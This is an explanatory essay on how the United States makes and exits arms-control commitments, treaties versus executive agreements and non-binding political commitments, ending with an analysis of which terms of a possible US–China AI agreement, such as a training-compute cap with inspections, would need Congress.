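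Executive agreements have also helped reduce arsenals indirectly. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy up to 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons over twenty years, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads. The agreements included checks that the uranium came from weapons, and Russian observers could confirm that the United States did not use it in new ones. Under other agreements, the United States sent Russia money and equipment to transport, store and dismantle warheads, through a programme that Congress had funded in 1991. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that none of these agreements obliged either country to reduce its arms, though they made reductions more likely and more secure.

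The approach has limits when the main purpose is to stop a military activity. Koplow (2015), in *Nuclear Arms Control by a Pen and a Phone*, recommends steps the executive branch could take without the Senate to preserve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He accepts that each step would achieve only part of what the treaty would, and he calls all of them inferior to a prompt vote of consent.

### Can majorities replace two-thirds of the Senate?

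Lawyers have argued since at least the 1940s about whether Congress can approve by ordinary majorities anything the Senate could approve as a treaty. In 1945 Myres McDougal and Asher Lans described treaties and agreements approved by Congress as interchangeable. Supporters of this view point out that the Constitution does not describe treaties as the only way to make international agreements. It also gives Congress powers over trade, war and defence, which Congress can combine with the President's power over foreign relations. Approval by both houses gives the House a vote, which it does not have on treaties.

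Laurence Tribe took the opposite view in 1995. He argued from the text and structure of the Constitution that the Treaty Clause is exclusive, so an agreement important enough to be a treaty must go through the two-thirds vote. That requirement would offer no protection if a President could always choose the easier route, because 34 senators could no longer block a treaty once the President called it something else.

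Under a view between these two, ordinary majorities are enough for subjects such as trade, but major military commitments belong in treaties. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution to this effect. The resolution stated that agreements involving significant political, military or economic commitments should go to the Senate for advice and consent, and that the President should consult the committee about which agreements qualified. It expressed only the Senate's opinion and could not have bound the President.

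Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, is more concerned about Presidents acting alone. She argues that Congress has gradually given away its authority over international agreements for more than a century, leaving the executive branch alone to make law on an immense range of subjects. In her view, the President should lead but should not be the only participant. This objection applies to loose delegation and sole executive agreements, but not to a joint resolution on a finished text like SALT I.

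Practice gives some support to each side. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that neither the Constitution nor the 1961 Act required the President to choose a particular form for an arms agreement, but that, with one exception, every significant arms control agreement of recent decades had gone to the Senate as a treaty. This record shows that senators expect such agreements to be submitted as treaties. It is weaker evidence that the Constitution requires this, because Congress wrote the alternative into § 2573(b), and neither house seems to have thought at the time that doing so infringed on the Senate's treaty power.

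### The Justice Department's opinion

The fullest official defence of the congressional route came on 25 November 1996, when the Clinton administration was trying to change the ABM Treaty. The White House asked the Justice Department whether Congress could authorise the President to modify an existing treaty substantially by executive agreement. The department concluded that it could, even for an arms control treaty. Its argument has four steps:

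1. A treaty may create rules in American law, and it creates obligations between countries.
2. Congress can override the rules in American law by passing a later statute, as the Supreme Court has accepted since the nineteenth century.
3. The obligations to another country continue after such a statute, but the countries can change them by agreement.
4. The President's power over foreign relations, together with the powers of Congress, is enough to make that new agreement.

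The fourth step is the contested one. To support it, the department cites Congress's powers over war and defence. After the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, for example, Congress used a joint resolution in 1921 to end the war with Germany. The department also cites § 2573(b), SALT I and two sets of agreements about American participation in monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai, which Congress approved in 1975 and 1981.

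The department even relies on the Biden Condition of 1988, which lets a President adopt a new interpretation of a treaty with either the Senate's consent or a new statute. It reasons that a statute should therefore also be enough to change a treaty's obligations. This is one of its weaker arguments, because senators could accept a statute as a safeguard against reinterpretation without accepting it as a substitute for a treaty.

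The department's claim that the courts have firmly accepted congressional–executive agreements also calls for some caution, because the two main Supreme Court decisions the department cites, from 1892 and 1928, concerned tariffs, which the Constitution clearly places under Congress's control. The opinion acknowledges Tribe's disagreement in a footnote. The executive branch normally follows such opinions, but they do not bind Congress or the courts.

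The opinion also leaves open how far a President could change a treaty without Congress. It suggests that a President who can end a treaty alone may also be able to release the United States from particular duties under it. The same reasoning would not allow the President to add new duties, as an agreement to limit more weapons would.

Clinton could not use the opinion to get the 1997 missile-defence agreements approved by joint resolution. Republicans controlled both houses, so he had no majority for one. Congress would also have had to repeal or override its 1994 law requiring an Article II treaty for such changes.

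Senators from both parties continued to insist that arms limits be submitted as treaties. In March 2002, while George W. Bush was negotiating the Moscow Treaty, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell that significant cuts in strategic weapons would require the Senate's advice and consent. The two had disagreed over INF and the test ban. If 41 senators took the same position on a future agreement, they could block a vote on a joint resolution by refusing cloture, whatever they thought of the agreement.

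## Political commitments: what they avoid and how long they last

A President who cannot find 67 votes for a treaty, or 60 to end debate on a joint resolution, can still make a political commitment, which needs no vote in Congress. Presidents have used such commitments to observe limits the Senate never approved, to withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons and to pause a war. Some have lasted for decades, but one collapsed within about a month.

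### Writing a promise that does not bind

In American practice, a document binds the United States in international law if the governments that made it intended it to. Its title does not settle the question, since the United States has signed some memoranda of understanding that it considers binding. Negotiators therefore show their intention through the wording. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department advises them to avoid the usual language of treaties:

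| Feature | Binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Treaty" or "agreement" | Often "memorandum of understanding" |
| Governments taking part | "Parties" | "Participants" |
| Promises | "Shall", "agree", "undertake" | "Should", "intend to", "expect to" |
| Start | "Enters into force" | "Comes into operation" |
| Closing words | "Done at" or "concluded at" a place | None of this kind |

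The department also suggests adding a sentence stating that the document is not legally binding.

In political commitments, many governments write "will" where a treaty would use "shall". The United States acknowledged this practice in a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. But the State Department advises its own negotiators to avoid "will" as well as "shall", because American lawyers do not accept that using "will" is enough to make a promise non-binding.

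Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is legally binding. In the 1990s the United States thought that certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain were binding, while those allies thought they were not. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, but Iran insisted that it was binding. Such a disagreement may cause no trouble until one government changes its policy and the other accuses it of breaking international law.

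### Why no vote is needed

The President's authority to make political commitments comes from the power to conduct diplomacy. The State Department gives the same explanation for every commitment it has reported since 2023: the President represents the country in foreign affairs and may decide what form diplomacy takes. The Supreme Court has never ruled on how far this power extends, but few lawyers dispute it.

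The President's power to make political commitments is broad because they have little legal effect. A political commitment does not become American law and cannot override a statute, so a President can carry it out only with powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Political commitments also fall outside the statutory ban on unauthorised arms limits.

Early defenders of the practice accepted that such promises might not last long. In 1917 the United States and Japan settled several disputes about China in an exchange of notes. Secretary of State Robert Lansing told senators in 1919 that the notes had no binding force and that they declared American policy for "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy".

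### How common they have become

Nobody in the US government kept a full list of political commitments before 2023. To find out how many there were, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built two databases covering roughly three decades:

- **Joint statements.** The authors searched presidential papers and State Department archives and found more than 800 statements that American officials had issued with other governments, usually after high-level meetings.
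- **Formal documents.** They looked at 82 agencies and offices, filed 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued three departments that were slow to respond. This produced more than 2,400 documents from 34 agencies.

The number of formal documents rose over time, with faster growth from the late 2000s. Meanwhile, Presidents were making fewer binding agreements:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements per year |
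|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Part of the rise could come from better record-keeping, because agencies are less likely to have digital copies of older documents. But nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were using non-binding documents more. The collection also leaves out oral promises and exchanges of letters, and the Defense Department had handed over only several hundred of about 6,000 documents it had identified as potentially relevant, so the true total is probably much higher.

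Few of these documents resemble an arms treaty. More than half provide for cooperation between regulators, and about as many for exchanges of information. Defence is the main subject of 14 per cent of the formal documents, and preventing the spread of weapons is the main subject of 9 per cent. The data show that American officials routinely use political commitments, but not that such commitments can work for burdensome limits on weapons.

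Bradley and colleagues also found that agencies often ignore the State Department's drafting advice. The word "will" appears in 69 per cent of the formal documents and "shall" in 45 per cent. Even among documents that expressly state that they are non-binding, 31 per cent contain "shall".

Some political commitments have no shared text. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The White House announced this in a fact sheet, and China announced it in its own summary. The two governments have also used this method for AI. Neither government had published the underlying agreement when Bradley and colleagues wrote.

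### SALT II: seven years without the Senate

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his campaign, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

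Keeping the limits suited Reagan at first. The Soviet Union had active missile production lines and could have added warheads quickly, while the new American weapons were not yet ready. In June 1985 he decided to dismantle an older submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit on missiles with multiple warheads.

The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that its limits would no longer determine American decisions, citing Soviet violations. The United States exceeded one of them on 28 November, when it put its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service. Reagan did not need to give formal notice or ask Congress.

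The two governments had followed SALT II's main limits for more than seven years, longer than the treaty itself would have lasted. But the Soviet Union never got rid of the roughly 250 missile launchers and bombers that the treaty would have required it to eliminate by the end of 1981. As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, informal observance kept a ceiling in place but did not achieve everything that ratification would have.

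### 1991: withdrawals without a negotiation

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove shorter-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's commitments for Russia in January 1992.

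Bush acted quickly because the Soviet Union was breaking up and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. A treaty would have taken too long. By the summer of 1992, the United States had completed its main withdrawals, and Russia had brought back the short-range warheads from the other former republics. The Senate had received START I more than six months earlier and still had not voted on it.

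However, the two governments had not agreed on inspections, common definitions or data exchanges. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to complete its promised cuts. Outside experts estimate that Russia still has 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range warheads, but no agreement requires it to disclose the number. In 2023 Vladimir Putin said Russia had started moving some of these weapons to Belarus.

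The American withdrawals have lasted 35 years, through seven presidencies, but a future President could reverse them without notice. Congress has ordered the Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, and deploying it would undo part of Bush's 1991 withdrawals.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the level used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. International inspectors would monitor Iran's nuclear facilities.

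No government signed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and the State Department called it a political commitment. When a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why it was not a treaty, he answered, "Because you can't pass a treaty anymore." The administration could meet the US commitments because Congress had already given the President power to waive the sanctions.

Congress had expected this. In May 2015 it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, with only one senator voting against. The act applies to any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". It works in three steps:

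1. The President must send Congress the full text and a report on verification within five days of reaching the agreement.
2. Congress normally has 30 days to review it. For an agreement submitted in the summer of 2015, it had 60.
3. The President may not relieve sanctions imposed by statute during the review. If Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, it can block that relief for longer.

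The act gave Congress a vote, but one that was much easier for a President to win than a treaty vote. To stop the deal, both houses had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override Obama's veto by two-thirds. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could therefore save the deal by sustaining the veto. Obama did not need to use his veto, because on 10 September 2015 only 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two fewer than necessary.

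The main sanctions relief began in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first required steps. The review act also required the President to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was complying. Donald Trump refused to certify the deal in October 2017, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving it, which he could do without a vote. The inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump objected that several of them would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles.

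The United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though the UN Security Council had endorsed it in a resolution. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

### The duty to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress its executive agreements, but not its political commitments. Congress extended the requirement to some political commitments in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023, as Bradley (2024) notes in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*.

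The State Department must now send Congress the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" each month, with an explanation of the legal authority for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a document qualifies if it is likely to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either house's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked in writing for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States. The State Department supplied the text the following month.

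The duty has several weaknesses:

- **Timing.** The department normally reports a document after officials have finished it, so Congress may learn of a promise only when the government is already carrying it out.
- **Defence and intelligence.** The act exempts non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department supplied 540 of the formal documents in the 2023 study, more than any other agency.
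- **Oral promises.** The act requires officials to write down oral agreements that are binding. It has no similar rule for non-binding ones, and a court might conclude that Congress left it out on purpose.
- **Consequences.** Under the department's regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, a failure to follow the procedures does not affect a non-binding document's status.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the State Department's record in a 23 June 2026 report. It made seven recommendations, including faster and more complete reporting and a website that is easier to search.

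The publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, has sued the department for publishing some texts late and others not at all. On 31 August 2026 a federal court in Washington allowed most of the case to proceed, accepting that a publisher suffers a real injury when the government withholds information it is legally required to publish. The court has not yet decided whether the department broke the law. A ruling against the department would enforce publication but would not give Congress any power over the promises themselves.

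### The Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In June, with Pakistan mediating, the United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum to end the fighting and allow 60 days to work on a final deal. Trump and Iran's President, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it electronically on 17 June. The United States released the text the same day, according to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026).

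*Ceasefire Without End* (Stuster, 2026) sets out the main terms. Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was and allow free passage through the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. The United States would lift its naval blockade, impose no new sanctions and immediately waive existing sanctions on Iranian oil. The two governments still had to create a body to monitor compliance.

The memorandum did not always follow the State Department's drafting advice. Negotiators are supposed to avoid the word "undertake", but in one passage the United States "undertakes to terminate all types of sanctions" under a final deal. Pakistan's Prime Minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that the memorandum had entered into force immediately, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Iran sign Islamabad MoU, agreement takes immediate effect* (2026). The State Department nevertheless lists it as a qualifying non-binding instrument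 and cites only the President's constitutional authority for it.

Two days before the signing, senators from both parties demanded that Congress review the agreement, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The administration gave conflicting answers. Trump said he would send the memorandum to Congress. That same week, Vice President JD Vance said the administration was "quite confident" that it could lift sanctions temporarily without asking Congress, and cited an unpublished Justice Department opinion.

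On 22 June, five days after the signing, the Treasury issued a licence that allowed Iran to produce and sell oil for 60 days. A 30-day review could not have finished by then. *Policy Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group critical of the memorandum, argues that the review act prohibited any such relief. It bases this partly on a claim that Iran's nuclear promises make the memorandum binding.

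That claim is doubtful, but the argument holds without it because the act also covers political commitments. The memorandum froze Iran's nuclear programme and promised American action in return, so it seems to fit the act's definition. The act has no general exception for temporary agreements, although the administration might argue that Congress meant to review a final nuclear deal, not a ceasefire that sets up talks about one. Stuster goes further and writes that carrying out the memorandum without congressional approval would be illegal, but the act requires a review, not a vote in favour.

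The memorandum faltered before the dispute was settled. By 13 July, renewed fighting and disagreements over the Strait of Hormuz were undermining it, according to Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026). ProPakistani's *Iran Suspends Islamabad MoU* (2026) reported on 18 July that Iran had suspended all its commitments, saying the United States had broken the agreement first. If Trump had submitted the memorandum on the last day the review act allowed, Congress would still have had four days left to consider it.

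The 60 days ended in August without a final deal, as Iran's state broadcaster PressTV acknowledged in *Islamabad MoU* (2026). On 24 September the Senate voted 50 to 49 to reject a Democratic-led resolution to limit Trump's war powers over Iran, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

Both sides signed the memorandum within days of agreeing on the text, which shows how quickly a political commitment can be concluded. But it is weak evidence about how long such commitments last in general, because a ceasefire between two countries that have just been at war is fragile whatever its legal form. Senate approval would not have settled who controlled the strait.

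### Treaties can end without a vote too

A two-thirds vote does not prevent a later President from leaving a treaty. The Constitution says nothing about who may end one, and Presidents have left three major arms treaties without asking the Senate:

- George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defences.
- Trump left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.
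- Trump left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, also citing Russian violations.

The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, but those majorities did not legally protect the treaties from US withdrawal decades later. Both treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other parties time to respond.

Congress has tried to make withdrawal harder. A law passed in 2019 required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave Open Skies. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later said the requirement was unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress prohibited any President from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. No President has tested that ban, and no similar law covers arms treaties in general.

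| Promise | Form | Time in effect for the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad memorandum | Political commitment | 1 month | Iran suspended it |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Under 3 years | Trump left |
| SALT II limits | Political commitment | 7 years | Reagan exceeded them |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Political commitment | 14 years | A treaty replaced it |
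| 1991 withdrawals | Political commitment | 35 years so far | Russia has reversed some of its steps |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Congressional–executive agreement | 5 years | It expired as planned |
| Open Skies | Article II treaty | 19 years | Trump left |
| ABM | Article II treaty | 30 years | Bush left |
| INF | Article II treaty | 31 years | Trump left |

The treaties lasted longer on the whole, but the 1991 withdrawals have outlasted all three. The table also leaves out many agreements, so it cannot show how much an agreement's form affects how long it lasts.

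### Do stronger forms make agreements last?

Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, tested this on a much larger scale in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). He recorded which of several thousand American agreements made between 1982 and 2012 were still in force. He then compared how long they lasted using survival analysis, the method doctors use to compare how long patients live, because it can include agreements that have not yet ended.

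Article II treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko adjusted for differences such as subject matter. He suggests that the Senate vote works as a signal, because winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and political favours, and a President who does not expect to keep a promise is less likely to try. The vote also shows the other country that support goes beyond the President's own party.

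But Presidents may choose treaties for agreements they already expect to last, in which case the treaty form would be a sign of a durable deal and not a cause of one. Interviews by Bradley and colleagues give this objection some support. An Environmental Protection Agency official said the agency preferred non-binding documents because it might lose the money to carry them out. A Justice Department official said its antitrust lawyers used non-binding memoranda with China, India and Russia, and kept binding agreements for countries they knew better.

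Statistical adjustments can account for an agreement's subject or partner, but not for how confident the negotiators were. Nyarko's result is therefore good evidence that treaties last longer than executive agreements, but weaker evidence that making a fragile deal a treaty would save it. His data also exclude political commitments, and major arms agreements make up only a tiny part of the data.

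An agreement's legal form probably still has some effect. Leaving a treaty can be unlawful, leaving lawfully requires notice, and senators are on record supporting the treaty. Officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed said they preferred binding agreements when they wanted the other country to take its promises seriously. But in the arms cases, governments usually stopped observing limits when they no longer thought them worthwhile. Reagan kept to SALT II while he thought the limits restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States, and Bush left the ABM Treaty when he wanted a weapon it banned.

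## Which parts of a US–China AI deal would need Congress

The United States and China have already reached several understandings on AI without a Senate vote. All are political commitments. They cover human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but none limits what an AI company may build.

Only some terms of a stricter deal would need Congress, depending on whether they limit American armaments, whether the President can already carry them out at home, and whether they need money or a new law.

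### What the two governments have agreed so far

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these promises in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. China's official summary included the same point.

The promise required little change. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* notes that a US memorandum had set a similar rule for American forces a month earlier. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand control to AI, but China had until then resisted making any public declaration on the subject.

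Donald Trump met Xi three times in 2026. The official summaries of their May meeting in Beijing did not mention competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September Xi visited Washington, and both governments published short texts on AI:

- The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI.
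- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two arrangements but calls the technology AI.

The two passages, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details".

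At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

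China's account of the meeting was narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it did not present this as a joint agreement or mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

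| Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | White House statement | Official summary |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry list |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | Not in Xinhua's account |

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is therefore the weakest of the three, although its subject is the most important after nuclear weapons. Officials do not have to write down a non-binding oral promise, so Congress may never receive a text to examine.

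The United States has also promoted a wider political declaration on military AI, first issued in 2023. The State Department (2023) described it as "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not.

### How far the President can control AI companies

A promise to China would be worth little if the President could not make American companies comply. In June 2026 the administration tested how much control it had over them.

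Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI early that month. The order set up a framework for government oversight but did not make it mandatory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) describes this as the order's main failure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

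The department used export-control law, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to require a licence for exports of sensitive technology.
2. Its rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.
3. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public notice or consultation.

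On 26 June the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated changes of policy.

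The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Sending a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) abroad looks like an ordinary export, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to cover remote access by foreigners, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

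The department might argue that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the replies. But under the department's rules, the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release of it. On 23 June, a company sued over the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

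The order worked quickly despite these doubts. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. A President could probably keep an American model away from foreign users again, at least until a court intervened.

Export-control law offers no obvious basis for limiting the computing power used to train a model, because American staff who train one in an American data centre might not be exporting anything. The June order controlled who could use finished models, but it did not limit the computing power that Anthropic could use to train the next one.

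Other powers also fall short of letting a President limit AI training. In 2023 Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. The order did not cap those runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A President who ordered private companies to stop training models would face a similar challenge.

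Congress has more power than the President over private companies, but it also faces limits. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that courts might treat weights as protected speech, so any licensing law should include safeguards for free expression. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave only a narrow way to regulate models whose weights are public. A cap on training might avoid some of these problems because it would apply before any weights existed to publish.

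### Which terms need which form

The table gives the least formal arrangement that could carry each term in practice. The two governments could always choose a more formal one.

| Term | Does it limit "armaments"? | Can the President impose it at home? | Does it need money or a new law? | Least formal workable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | No | Yes, for government systems | A law, if companies must report | Political commitment |
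| Shared testing standards | No | Yes, if voluntary | A law, if compulsory | Political commitment |
| Human control of military decisions | Probably not | Yes | Not usually | Political commitment |
| Relaxed export controls | No | Mostly | Only where a statute fixes the control | Political commitment |
| Cap on private training compute | Probably not | No | A law | Political commitment with a US law |
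| Inspection of data centres and chips | Probably not, at civilian sites | Only if owners agree | Both | Political commitment with a US law |
| Limits on military AI | Yes, if they cover weapons | Yes | Sometimes | Political commitment; treaty or Act of Congress if binding and significant |

**Incident notification** is the easiest term because it resembles the 1963 hotline and the 1988 agreement on missile launches. The President could make it binding through a sole executive agreement. But many serious AI incidents would start inside private companies, and the US government could not reliably report them to China unless companies had to report them to the government.

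**Shared testing standards** don't need a vote in Congress while they remain voluntary. For example, officials could agree on how to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons without showing each other their models. Joint tests would be harder. The administration had not published its AI framework by October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

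**Human control of military decisions** mainly concerns how forces behave. The President commands the armed forces and could require an officer's approval for every major strike, much as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for naval crews. But a binding promise never to deploy weapons that choose their own targets would go further by prohibiting a type of weapon. The Shenzhen understanding leaves open whether it prohibits such weapons, because it does not define "major" or "involved".

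**Relaxed export controls** are the concession a President can offer most quickly. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department could license a better one without asking Congress, unless Congress passed a law against it. It could withdraw the licence just as easily, and it tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Beijing has good reason to discount such a promise.

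**Limits on military AI** come closest to the arms agreements that § 2573(b) covers. A binding ban on autonomous attack drones would limit armaments in the ordinary sense of the word, so it would need an Article II treaty or an Act of Congress if it were militarily significant. A limit on software for military planning or intelligence analysis is harder to classify because the statute does not define armaments.

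A compute cap on private developers seems to fall outside § 2573(b), because it would limit companies, not the armed forces' weapons. The 1994 agreement on plutonium reactors supports this reading, since it restricted an ingredient of weapons without limiting the weapons themselves. The argument would be weaker if the cap also applied to models the Pentagon trained for its own use.

Opponents could also quote the administration's reasoning. The June letter to Anthropic cited a rule on uses by foreign military intelligence. If the government treats a commercial model as a military danger when foreigners use it, senators could reasonably ask why a limit on such models would have no military significance.

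### A compute cap with inspections

Suppose that the two Presidents sign an agreement with these terms:

- No developer in either country may use more than 10^27 operations to train a model.
- Owners must register every data centre with more than 50,000 advanced chips.
- Each government's inspectors may visit twenty registered sites a year in the other country.
- A joint commission may update technical definitions but may not change the cap.

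Inspectors could check the cap because large training runs need a great many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The number of chips needed for a 100-day run at the cap is:

10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 289,000

A developer who stayed within the registration limit by using 50,000 chips would need about 579 days to finish the run. That is long enough to discourage cheating, although a developer could spread a run across several unregistered sites, and newer chips would shorten the time.

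A lower cap would require much more intrusive inspections. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations. A 100-day run at that level needs only about 289 H100s, so inspectors would have to find and monitor small clusters of chips as well as the largest data centres.

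#### As an Article II treaty

After the usual committee stage, the treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, or all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans.

Even if the Senate approved the cap as a treaty, it would probably also need a law. A treaty cannot by itself appropriate money for inspections or, in the usual legal view, create crimes. The Senate also often specifies that a treaty does not take effect in American courts without further legislation. In addition to the Senate's approval of the treaty, supporters would need a majority in the House to pass the law and, if opponents filibustered, 60 votes in the Senate.

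Inspections of private property have caused long delays before. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that governs inspections of American chemical companies. The law includes a procedure for obtaining a warrant when an owner refuses entry, because the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

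Another agreement, which gave inspectors from an international agency more access to civilian nuclear sites in the United States, took over ten years to enter into force. The United States signed it in June 1998, the Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the agreement entered into force in January 2009. Senators would probably be more suspicious of inspectors sent by China.

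US export rules would also affect inspections. A Chinese inspector who examined source code or model weights would almost certainly need a licence. One who counted chips might not, because the Commerce Department has said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of the technology. The agreement would have to specify what inspectors could see.

#### As a congressional–executive agreement

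The President would send the same text to both houses with a draft law. One law could approve the agreement, impose the cap on companies, authorise inspections and set penalties. It would need a majority in the House and 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, for example from 56 Democrats and four Republicans. Congress would usually provide the money in a separate spending bill.

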